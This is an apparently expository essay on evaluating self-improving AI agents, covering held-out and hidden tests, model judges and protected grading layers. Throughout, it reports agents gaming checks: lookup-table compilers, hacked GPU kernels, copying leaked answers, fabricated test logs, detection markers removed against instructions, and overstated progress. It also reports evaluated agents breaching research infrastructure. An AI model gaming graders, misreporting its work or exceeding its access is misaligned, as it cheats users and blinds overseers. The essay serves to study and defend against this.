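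Giving both versions the same tasks helps, because a task that both pass or both fail adds no noise to the comparison. It helps more when the two versions differ on fewer tasks. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test bed where coding agents improve other agents, provides a realistic figure. In one run, a coding agent edited a harness for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The edited version passed ten tasks that the original had failed and failed seven that it had passed, so the two differed on 19% of the tasks. At that rate, detecting a gain of two percentage points would still take about 3,700 tasks.

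A small net gain can mean little. In the same run, the number of tasks passed rose from 27 to 30, but 17 tasks switched between passing and failing, so the standard error of the net change is about four tasks. In another run, the coding agent tried a version on 20 of the tasks and it passed nine, or 45%, which looked like progress. On all 89 tasks, the finished version passed 27, the same number as the original. A full evaluation cost about $180, so it is tempting to test on only 20 tasks.

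Running each task several times reduces the noise from the agent's own randomness, but not the noise from which tasks were chosen. A small set can still reveal a large drop in performance. For example, 40 tasks are usually enough to detect a change that cuts the success rate from 70% to 35%.

### Near-duplicates, public answers and rotating sets

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent of each other and of the development set, and real records often violate both assumptions. A customer who writes three times about the same parcel produces three similar emails, so 30 held-out emails from ten such customers carry little more information than ten emails would.

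The damage is worse when the copies fall on both sides of the split. Suppose the shop from earlier has 30 gate emails and a 60% success rate, and 12 of the gate emails closely resemble development emails. A candidate that has memorised the development answers will get all 12 right instead of about seven, which raises its gate score by 16 points without benefiting future customers. The shop can prevent most of this by keeping all emails from the same customer or conversation on one side of the split. It can also put older emails in the development set and newer ones in the gate set, which better matches how the agent will receive new requests.

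Public benchmarks leak in a different way, because their answers may already be online. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser in their system could copy answers from public replicas of the benchmarks into the agent, and that they did not guard against this. A private set avoids this problem, but then outsiders can't check the scores.

Even a private set of tasks leaks over time, because every decision to accept or reject a candidate reveals a little about the tasks. A developer can therefore replace part of the set each quarter. The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the developer has to test the incumbent on them too before comparing it with a candidate.

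### Hidden tests of the same task

When a single task takes an agent hours, collecting hundreds of them is impractical. A developer can instead hold out some of the tests for each task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 programming tasks, whose reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines of code for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel.

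For each task the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests combine the features. In the database task, for instance, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test may require all of these in one query. The specification says that the finished program must handle such combinations, and the reference solution for each task passes both sets of tests. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

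Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

Zhao and colleagues collected about 2,000 runs from the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, using several models with OpenCode. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how the surrounding program searched for solutions. Models with better scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, tended to have smaller gaps, but all of them had some gap.

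The gap also grew with the size of the program. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level nine runs in ten stay below) rose by about 27 points, though the abstract gives 28. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

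### Reward hacking or failure to generalise

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap, and one of their cases does show reward hacking. When asked for a C compiler, Codex wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version just looked up each program and returned the stored result, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose the table because it ranked versions by their visible scores. This replacement raised the proxy and lowered the target, which fits the definition by Skalse and colleagues. A gate that used the hidden tests would have kept the genuine compiler.

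Most of the gap seems to come from programs whose features worked separately but not together. Zhao and colleagues found many of these in the sample they inspected, and few deliberate exploits. In one case they judged not deliberate, a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

An honest but imperfect programmer would produce a gap too. Say each feature works correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. Tests of single features then pass 95% of the time, and tests that need three features pass 86% of the time (0.95³). If a larger program's tests need ten features each, they pass only 60% of the time. The gap grows from 9 points to 35 without any gaming, which could explain part of why it grows with code size.

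Similar evidence comes from a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It was developed on a different collection of over 900 test programs, and nobody had optimised it against SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of those tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the gap came from hidden tests that require a compiler to reject an invalid program. The collection used in development contained only valid programs, so testing had not revealed that the compiler accepted invalid ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it looks more like an omission in the choice of test cases.

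It is safer to read Δ as the amount by which the visible score overstates how well the program meets its specification. A positive Δ can result from cheating or from an unfinished program, and Δ can be zero for a program that fails every test. The broader label is still defensible, because the specification requires combinations, the agent can read it, and a developer who ships a broken database doesn't much care whether the agent meant to cheat.

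The distinction matters for closing the gap, because hiding tests from the agent would defeat the lookup table but wouldn't make the database's features work together. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, a drop of about three tests, since that task has only 11 hidden ones. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

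### More steps, wider gaps

An appendix to *SpecBench* reports an earlier study of what happens as optimisation continues. Agents using three models from late 2025 worked for up to 100 steps on 43 tasks from KernelBench, where the goal is to write faster GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI models. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernel in training a whole model and measured the training speed. They counted it as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster by itself but training either failed or was no faster.

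The rate rose from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100 steps. Pooled over all agents and settings, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations showed a visible gain without a real one, as did 46.8% on ten algorithm-design tasks where the agents saw only some of the test cases.

Here too, the "hacking" label may be wrong for some tasks. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, and noise in the timing could hide that. A useful but minor improvement would then count as hacking. The rate also tends to rise with the number of steps, because a task can count only after its visible score improves, and more tasks improve in 100 steps than in ten. Even so, a developer who watched only the visible score would have been wrong about more than half the tasks by the end.

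Asking the agents to review their own search for exploits had mixed effects. On the kernel tasks, two ways of triggering the review lowered the rate from 78.5% to about 60%, and two others did not lower it. On the algorithm tasks, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Keeping the optimiser away from the test data

Hidden tests must also stay hidden, and Ursekar and colleagues tried both enforcing this and only asking for it. In VeRO, a coding agent, the optimiser, edits a separate target agent. The optimiser can read the training tasks and records of past attempts through tools that block access to the test tasks. File permissions keep it from editing the evaluation code. Another tool runs at most eight evaluations, and every edit creates a saved version. Ursekar and colleagues say in their summary that they use validation tasks to choose the winning version and run the test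 tasks only twice, on the original agent and on the winner.

They ran eight optimiser set-ups three times on each of five benchmarks, for 120 runs, with GPT-4.1 mini inside the target agents. The best set-up raised the average score from 50% to 61%. The score rose from 38% to 55% on a customer-service benchmark and from 61% to 73% on factual questions, but improved little or not at all on science questions and mathematics. On GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, it rose from 7% to 26%, but that result is less secure because GAIA had 87 validation tasks and no separate test set. The customer-service benchmark had 115 test tasks but only 20 validation tasks, so chance could easily affect which version was chosen.

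Ursekar and colleagues then removed the barriers and gave the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct access to 98 training and 100 test questions in science. Its written instructions were not to look at individual test questions and to run no more than eight evaluations on the training set. A second model flagged ten of the 258 messages in the log as violations. In one, the agent printed a test question and its answer to "check the dataset structure." It also ran nine different training evaluations and argued that one didn't count.

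The ten messages don't represent ten separate incidents, since six concern the same overrun and two of the others are a command and its output. Seeing a few of the 100 answers would also barely change the test score. It may be more serious that, after scoring one version on the test set, the agent decided to score a second to see whether it did better. The rules allowed this, but it would have turned the test set into a gate set. This was a single run, but it shows that an instruction isn't enough to keep test data secret.

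Even a clean test set measures only the kinds of task it contains. In another experiment, the optimiser added a tool for checking answers in several steps. The agent gained about 6 points on GAIA but lost 18 on simple factual questions, where the extra checking interfered. A gate that used only GAIA would have accepted the change.

### What held-out selection does for evolving text

Agents that change only their instructions provide the clearest test of held-out selection. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) built RSEA, a system that puts an evolving text in front of every task. The text contains a general strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. In each generation, the agent attempts some development tasks, and its model uses the results to rewrite all three parts. RSEA then scores the new text on a separate validation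 set. If the new text scores at least as well as the current one, the search continues from it, but RSEA saves it as the best version only if it beats the highest score so far. The initial best version is an empty text, so if no rewrite beats it, RSEA returns the ordinary agent.

Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with the ordinary agent and with Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes as it goes and has no gate. All three used the same small open model on each benchmark.

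| Benchmark | Test tasks | Ordinary agent | RSEA | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 134, five runs each | 64.6% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 60 | 41.7% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping, score 0 to 1) | 100 | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.136 |
| GAIA | 30 | 16.7% | 13.3% | not run |

On WebShop, every text RSEA produced scored worse on the validation tasks than using no text, so the gate rejected them all. RSEA therefore ran as the ordinary agent, and the difference between their scores, 0.437 and 0.429, is noise. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which has no gate, lost two-thirds of the score. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this loss to the missing gate, but the two methods also write different kinds of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

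Nguyen and colleagues isolated the effect of holding tasks out on ALFWorld by letting RSEA select texts on the same tasks it learned from. The chosen text scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on the test. With the gate, which selects on held-out tasks, the test score was 67.3%. The ordinary agent scored 63.6%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the 33-point drop as severe overfitting, and the 100% score did severely overstate the agent's performance. On this benchmark, holding tasks out made the measurement more accurate but improved the agent's test score by only 0.6 points.

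Validation scores can also be misleading. On τ-bench, the best validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 over the generations, yet the chosen text did no better than the ordinary agent on the test. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the strict rule guarantees safety only on the validation tasks, and their sets were small. On ALFWorld, 30 tasks had to serve for both learning and validation. The average there also hid a drop in success at cleaning objects, from 80.0% to 73.5%, while success at examining them rose from 6.7% to 26.7%.

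### When a second batch of tasks arrives

Developers usually optimise an agent more than once, and Wang and colleagues tested what happens the second time. They took 22 of the hardest tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and gave three optimisers the same starting agent, built on GPT-5.5. Each optimiser had 200 attempts to improve the agent on the first 12 tasks. The researchers then scored each resulting agent on all 22 tasks and gave each optimiser another 200 attempts with all 22 available.

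GEPA, as used here, rewrites the agent's prompt, and Meta Harness edits the agent's code. RELAI-VCL, which belongs to the researchers' own company, can edit either and rejects any change that makes the agent fail a task it could already solve. Each agent tried every task twice, so the published percentages convert to whole numbers of successes. Subtracting the first column below from the second gives the successes on the ten new tasks. This assumes that the scores for all 22 tasks reuse the earlier attempts, as the published figures for RELAI-VCL suggest.

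| Agent | First 12 tasks after round one (of 24) | All 22 tasks before round two (of 44) | Ten new tasks only (of 20) | All 22 tasks after round two (of 44) |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Not optimised | 15 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 13 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA overfitted because its agent scored below the unoptimised one when the new tasks arrived, but the difference was one attempt out of 44. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it grew from five lines to 103 in the first round, mostly through named lessons about individual tasks that are unlikely to help with others.

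The researchers also conclude that only RELAI-VCL both carried over to new tasks and kept improving. On the ten new tasks, however, Meta Harness did slightly better, with 14 successes to 13. The last column doesn't measure generalisation, because by then the optimisers had worked on all 22 tasks. A third batch of unseen tasks would have shown whether RELAI-VCL's second-round gain was real. The study provides stronger evidence that first-round scores were a poor predictor of results on new tasks, since Meta Harness gained least on the first 12 tasks and most on the new ones.

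*SEAGym* (Zheng et al., 2026), which presents an environment for evaluating agents that evolve, reports a similar risk over longer sequences. Frequent updates may not improve held-out performance, and a version that was useful midway may collapse later, so a single audit at the end would miss the earlier, useful version.

### Measuring what the selection score leaves out

A held-out set can also check for behaviour that nobody selected for. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In their system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner research agent, which tries to improve programs in machine learning, algorithm design and agent engineering. The inner agent sees a public score as it works. A private score on held-out data then determines whether the rewritten version of the inner agent replaces the old one.

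Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The private tasks served as a gate set, so the final score is probably somewhat inflated. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the starting agent and the versions from steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks not used for selection. Higher scores are better on all four, and the ± figures are standard errors.

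| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 10 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 22 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 18 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 1 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

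Both later versions beat the starting agent on every held-out test, which is strong evidence that the rewrites helped beyond the tasks used to select them. The lead over the human-built agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. On two benchmarks it is within the noise, and the forecasting result comes from three runs of one task. The human-built agent was the outer agent throughout this run, so the system was not yet improving itself in the full sense. When the researchers used the step-47 agent as the outer agent instead, it did about as well, with an average final score of 0.780 against 0.782 for the human-built agent, over three runs each.

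The test for reward hacking used GPU kernels, a kind of task not used in selection. As in the earlier kernel study, the agents saw only how fast a kernel ran alone. Srikanth and colleagues set a stricter standard this time. They counted a kernel as hacking if it ran more than 2% faster alone but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there, so a kernel could count even if it made training slightly faster. Over 38 pairings of a kernel with a model to train, the hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

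The counts are 21, then 15, then 12 pairings, compared with 15 for the human-built agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the pairings are independent. They may not be, because one kernel can appear with several models. The three-pairing difference between the last count and the human-built agent's could easily be chance. An agent that fails to speed up a kernel also counts as not hacking, so the rate should be read together with the number of kernels that really made training faster.

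One of the accepted changes could explain some of the fall. The step-85 agent adds to every request for code a reminder that a private test will follow and that robust solutions are preferable. It also fixed a fault in one task's held-out scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed. The fix was legitimate, but it means that the agent's code could affect a held-out score, and an illegitimate patch could have done so in the same way.

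## Grading the agent and protecting the grader

Hidden tasks still need a grader, which may be a person, a program that applies an exact check, or a second language model. All three make mistakes, and repeated selection makes those mistakes matter more. If a grader regularly passes a certain kind of bad answer, the gate will keep accepting changes that produce more of them.

### Exact checks, people and model judges

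An exact check applies a fixed rule, such as whether a program's tests pass or a refund equals $40. It costs almost nothing to run, and an agent can't talk it into a better mark, but it covers only what its author thought of. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a check for agents that quote the offending part of a contract. It compares the set of words in the agent's quotation, A, with the set in a reference quotation, B, and passes the agent if

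|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ≥ 0.5

Suppose the reference contains 50 different words, 20 of which form the sentence that matters. An agent that quotes only that sentence scores 0.4 and fails, while one that copies the whole passage succeeds. Under this check, a self-modifying agent would learn to quote too much.

Other checks pass incorrect work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. Researchers told three models from early 2026 to pass each check without solving the task or seeing the check's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A model judge separated the shortcuts from the genuine solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms in the first 49 flagged tasks they reviewed. The audit measures how many checks an agent could defeat if it tried, not how often agents try. Buntz (2026),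 in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a team at Berkeley got full marks on six of eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Human raters can recognise a good answer even in a form nobody foresaw, but they are slow. At five minutes a reply, grading 1,000 replies takes 83 hours for each candidate. Shankar and colleagues found that raters also disagree with each other and change their criteria as they grade. Some errors are systematic. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that training on people's preferences can reward a model for agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. An agent that keeps whatever its raters like could therefore learn to flatter them.

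A model judge can read free text and grade thousands of replies in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but its errors are often biased in one direction. In one of Wahi's examples, a judge gave four out of five for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used and would crash under load. A human expert gave the program one. Another program silently discarded its own error reports, and the judge praised this as defensive.

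| Grader | Cost of one verdict | Typical errors | What a self-modifying agent can learn |
|--|--|--|--|
| Exact check | Almost nothing, once someone has written it | Passes shortcuts; fails correct work in an unexpected form | To meet the rule without doing the task, or to copy the expected form |
| Person | Minutes of skilled time | Inconsistency; a liking for agreeable answers | To please the rater |
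| Model judge | One call to a model | Leniency towards polished work; sensitivity to particular words | To write what the judge prefers to read |

A sensible division is to use exact checks wherever they fit, a model judge for the rest, and people to check the judge.

### Calibrating a judge against people

Suppose staff at the support company mark 200 of the agent's replies as good or bad. The judge then grades the same replies without seeing the staff's marks.

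| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|--|--|--|--|
| Staff say good | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Staff say bad | 24 | 36 | 60 |

They agree on 169 replies, or 84.5%. That sounds high, but a judge that passed everything would agree with the staff on 70%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected if the judge and the staff each passed the same share of replies as before but picked them at random. With c = 0.785 × 0.70 + 0.215 × 0.30 = 0.614, κ is 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

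For a gate, it is more useful to know the two kinds of error separately. This judge passes a share s = 95% of good replies and a share f = 40% of bad ones. If the true share of good replies is p, the judge's pass rate is q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The incumbent's pass rate of 78.5% corresponds to 70% good replies. A candidate with a pass rate of 84% would have 80% good replies, so a rise of 5.5 points on the judge's scale means a real gain of ten points. But dividing by 0.55 to get the real gain also nearly doubles the sampling error. f also has a standard error of about six points, because it was estimated from only 60 bad replies.

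The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the candidate as on the incumbent. Suppose the candidate's replies are no better, but its bad ones contain phrases that make the judge more likely to pass them, so 60% of them pass instead of 40%. The pass rate rises to 84.5%, and the formula gives an estimate of 81% good replies, although the true figure is still 70%. The company therefore needs its staff to mark a fresh sample of a candidate's replies before adopting it.

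The company also has to measure agreement on cases it did not use to tune the judge, because a judge's prompt can overfit just as an agent's can. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 code directories and reached 80% exact agreement with the reference scores. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the gap may come from the reference scores, because senior engineers scored the original 15 and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39.

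Even the 51.9% isn't a clean test result, because it comes from the best of six versions that Wahi tried on those 54 directories. The first version matched 25 scores, four rewrites of the instructions matched between 23 and 25, and a sixth version, which had to write its reasons before its score, matched 28. Wahi concludes that the order of the output matters more than the wording of the rubric. Asking for reasons first is easy and worth doing, but matching three more scores than the first version is only slight evidence that it helps.

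### When an optimiser works against a faulty grader

Wahi is mainly concerned with what happens when software optimises against such a judge for months. The system, PROCTOR, improves the prompts of agents that review contracts, legal compliance and code, using ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases. A coordinating agent has all the tools, runs the tests and applies the changes. Of the three other models, one diagnoses failures, one drafts an edit to the prompt, and one, called the Teacher, grades the draft. Some of the failures date from earlier versions that did not separate these roles.

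Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the paper describes twelve. The paper groups them into judge bias, faults in the harness or metric, wrong reference labels, and reward hacking. Judge bias includes misjudging severity, as when one judge failed an agent because it reported an unlawful three-year contract term but not a stray semicolon.

The harness fault appeared when an optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, which made the judge's output unreadable. The harness then filled in a score of three out of five for everything. Because human scores cluster near three, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the gate promoted the empty rubric.

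A data import fault labelled some unlawful contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses in them, the grader counted its reports as false alarms, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In the reward-hacking case, the optimiser filled every explanation with words the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's accuracy at finding defects stayed the same.

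Wahi discovered the worst cheating by accident. In a suite of 47 contract cases, one had a mistaken expected answer, which required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47. The agents had found the expected answers in files left over from earlier evaluations. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%. Across six suites, the runs with leaked answers all scored 100%, and the runs without them scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

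Wahi now plants such unpassable cases, calls them canaries, and audits any run with a perfect score. It would be safer to audit any run that passes a canary, because an agent that copies only some of the answers can pass it and still score below 100%. Canaries detect leaked answers but not flattery, since an agent that uses words that raise the judge's score has no reason to report a full stop. Wahi acknowledges that an agent could also recognise the canary and fail it deliberately.

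The other remedies are sandboxes without stored answers, models that see only what the coordinator sends them, a frozen held-out set that reveals only its pass rate, and mechanical checks on every edit. These checks limit the size of the edit, look for instructions to use forbidden tools, and confirm that the agent's output still has the right format. An edit that fails any of them is rejected, even if the Teacher approves it.

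Over about 50 iterations, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the Teacher had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others were the empty rubric and the leaked answers. These incidents prompted the safeguards, so they aren't evidence that the safeguards work, and a person caught the empty rubric. The best evidence that the prompts improved comes from the suite of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers the match unlikely to be coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases.

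PROCTOR still depends on a model judge, the Teacher, because only it can assess whether an edit states a general rule or memorises a case. The drafting model sees the Teacher's objections and may revise a rejected edit up to three times, so it can also learn what this particular Teacher accepts. Running the tests uses nearly all the tokens, the units of text that models process. On the 100-case suite, it used about 45 million, compared with about 15,000 for writing and reviewing the edit.

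### A robot that optimised the evaluator's error

Exact checks can mislead an optimiser just as badly when they misrepresent the world. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) reports 123 rounds of improvement on a simulated kitchen robot. Coding agents studied the robot's failures, wrote new skills and installed extra models. Only people could change the evaluators, the tests, the system's memory and the description of the robot's body. The agents' changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed its main task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge.

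One evaluator treated everything within a fixed distance of the arm's base as reachable. The agent learned to park the robot at that limit. In hundreds of recorded successes, the robot was within a millimetre of it, and the arm then couldn't reach the objects it tried to grasp. Wang doesn't regard this as adversarial, because the agent did what the evaluator rewarded. The behaviour still harmed the robot's performance, and a more capable agent would probably find such evaluator errors sooner.

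Checking only the final outcome didn't solve the problem, because a gate that did so would have rewarded luck. The robot sometimes succeeded at putting an object in the sink, but mostly because it dropped the object elsewhere and the object happened to fall in.

People made 113 repairs to the evaluators and the rest of the harness, about twice the number of changes the system accepted from the agents. The agents helped find the faults. When one declined to attempt a fix, its explanation often pointed to a real bug in the harness. A developer can use this by letting the agent report suspected grading errors but not correct them. These results come from a single long run in which Wang switched the agents to a newer model partway through, so the ratio of repairs to accepted changes may not hold for other systems.

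### Loops that grade their own progress

The easiest grader to set up is the agent itself. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested self-grading with an agent that edits a website to win more sign-ups. A simulator of the site's visitors counted the sign-ups for each version, and the agent couldn't access it. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep, with three runs of six changes each. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

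| What decides | Changes accepted (of 18) | Accepted without a real gain | Highest average sign-ups | Final average sign-ups |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| The agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model as judge | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but 30 of those changes brought none. Because the gate accepted these claims, it let every change through, and the site gradually lost part of its early gains. Agents also overstated their results in Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

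The judge did better, but it still accepted four changes that lowered sign-ups and rejected three of the eight that raised them, even though it could read the full files, each change and its own earlier verdicts. Its reasons sounded like ordinary marketing advice, but it couldn't tell from the page how these simulated visitors would react. On a second task, where success meant meeting written requirements such as a word count, the same judge accepted no useless changes, while half of the changes that the self-report gate accepted achieved nothing.

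Park and Choi conclude that what a judge can see matters more than how capable it is. The contrast between the two tasks supports this, though with only three runs each. The simulator's record is perfect by definition, since it both made the decisions and measured the results. It also returns the same count every time for the same page, whereas counts from real customers would vary.

The simulator also did not account for what the owner wanted. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose by seven, and the simulator counted this as progress. The judge rejected the change because it would bring in unverified accounts, and many owners would have rejected it too.

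### Putting the grader out of reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why a grader needs protection from the agent it grades. According to Sakana AI's account, agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, and produced false logs of the results. The researchers asked the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using markers that identified genuine tool use. In some cases the system found solutions, but one version removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector reported success although the problem remained. The researchers caught this because they could trace every change to the agent's code.

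The agent didn't need to alter the detector, because it controlled the evidence the detector used. A protected layer therefore has to include the grader, the answers, the gate and the records, and the agent must not be able to read or edit any of them.

| Part | If the agent can edit it | If the agent can read it |
|--|--|--|
| Grader, including a judge's prompt | It can pass its own bad work | It can tailor its answers to the rubric |
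| Answers | It can change what counts as correct | It can copy them |
| Gate | It can lower the threshold or install a rejected version | It can aim to just clear the threshold |
| Records of actions and scores | It can erase signs of failure | It can learn held-out tasks from old test logs |

Software outside the agent should write the records while the agent works. Developers should hide the tests from the agent but still tell it what the users require. A candidate has to read the held-out questions to answer them, so if it has a lasting memory, the developer must wipe everything it stored during the test. Otherwise, the proposer may find the questions there later.

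Written instructions won't enforce any of this, as the removed markers show. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, point out that an agent can cheat with the same tools that make it useful. Park and Choi put the agent and the simulator on separate networks with no connection between them. Before each run, they confirmed that a trusted program could fetch a secret text from the simulator's network and that the agent could not. They then searched the agent's output for that text in every cycle and never found it. Wahi also separates powers so that no component can both propose a change and apply it.

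A protected layer prevents the agent from changing the measurement, but it can't correct a measurement that was already wrong. Wang's agents couldn't edit the evaluator, but they exploited its error. Isolation can also fail. Phan and colleagues describe the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation compromised research infrastructure and then breached another company, Hugging Face. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

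### How often agents cheat when they can

Researchers can measure cheating reliably by planting an opportunity to cheat and recording which agents take it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* introduced this method on text games, and Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied it to 89 command-line tasks. They placed each task's reference solution and tests in a folder the agent could open, and software logged every access to those files. Five models attempted the tasks, first with no warning and then with four increasingly specific warnings. Each figure is the percentage of completed runs in which the agent accessed the files.

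| Model | No warning | May contain a vulnerability | May contain an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

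The second column is the most realistic case, because a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet. That general warning roughly halved the rate for four models. The rate rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the increase was small enough that it could be chance.

Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the software records only the planted shortcuts. That is true for cheating as a whole, but not every access is clearly cheating. They say the folder's notice tells agents to stay out, but the text they print only explains what the folder contains. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. Access after an explicit ban is much harder to excuse.

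*CheatBench* covers a wider range of work, from mathematical proofs to board games. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work but includes a clue to a shortcut. The average score over ten categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Nine of the categories count attempts to cheat, and the tenth measures how far an agent shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion. In several of the tasks, honest work can't pass. The checker for the jigsaw puzzles, for example, rejects the correct number of pieces. The scores therefore describe how agents behave under strong temptation and aren't rates for everyday work.

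The most worrying result in *CheatBench* for agents that edit their own harness is that a model's cheating rate can depend heavily on the harness. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in its maker's harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. The difference was much smaller for most of the other five models, and GPT-6 Astra cheated slightly less in the general-purpose harness. An agent that edits its harness can therefore become much more likely to cheat without any change to its model's weights. A developer who measured cheating only in the first version would miss this, so every candidate version needs its own test.

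The effect of adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt also varied by model. It lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for logging what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested took banned shortcuts in cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the institute asked the models about the shortcuts afterwards, they said less than half the time that taking them was wrong.

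Once a developer detects cheating, someone must decide how to score it. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider these figures robust.

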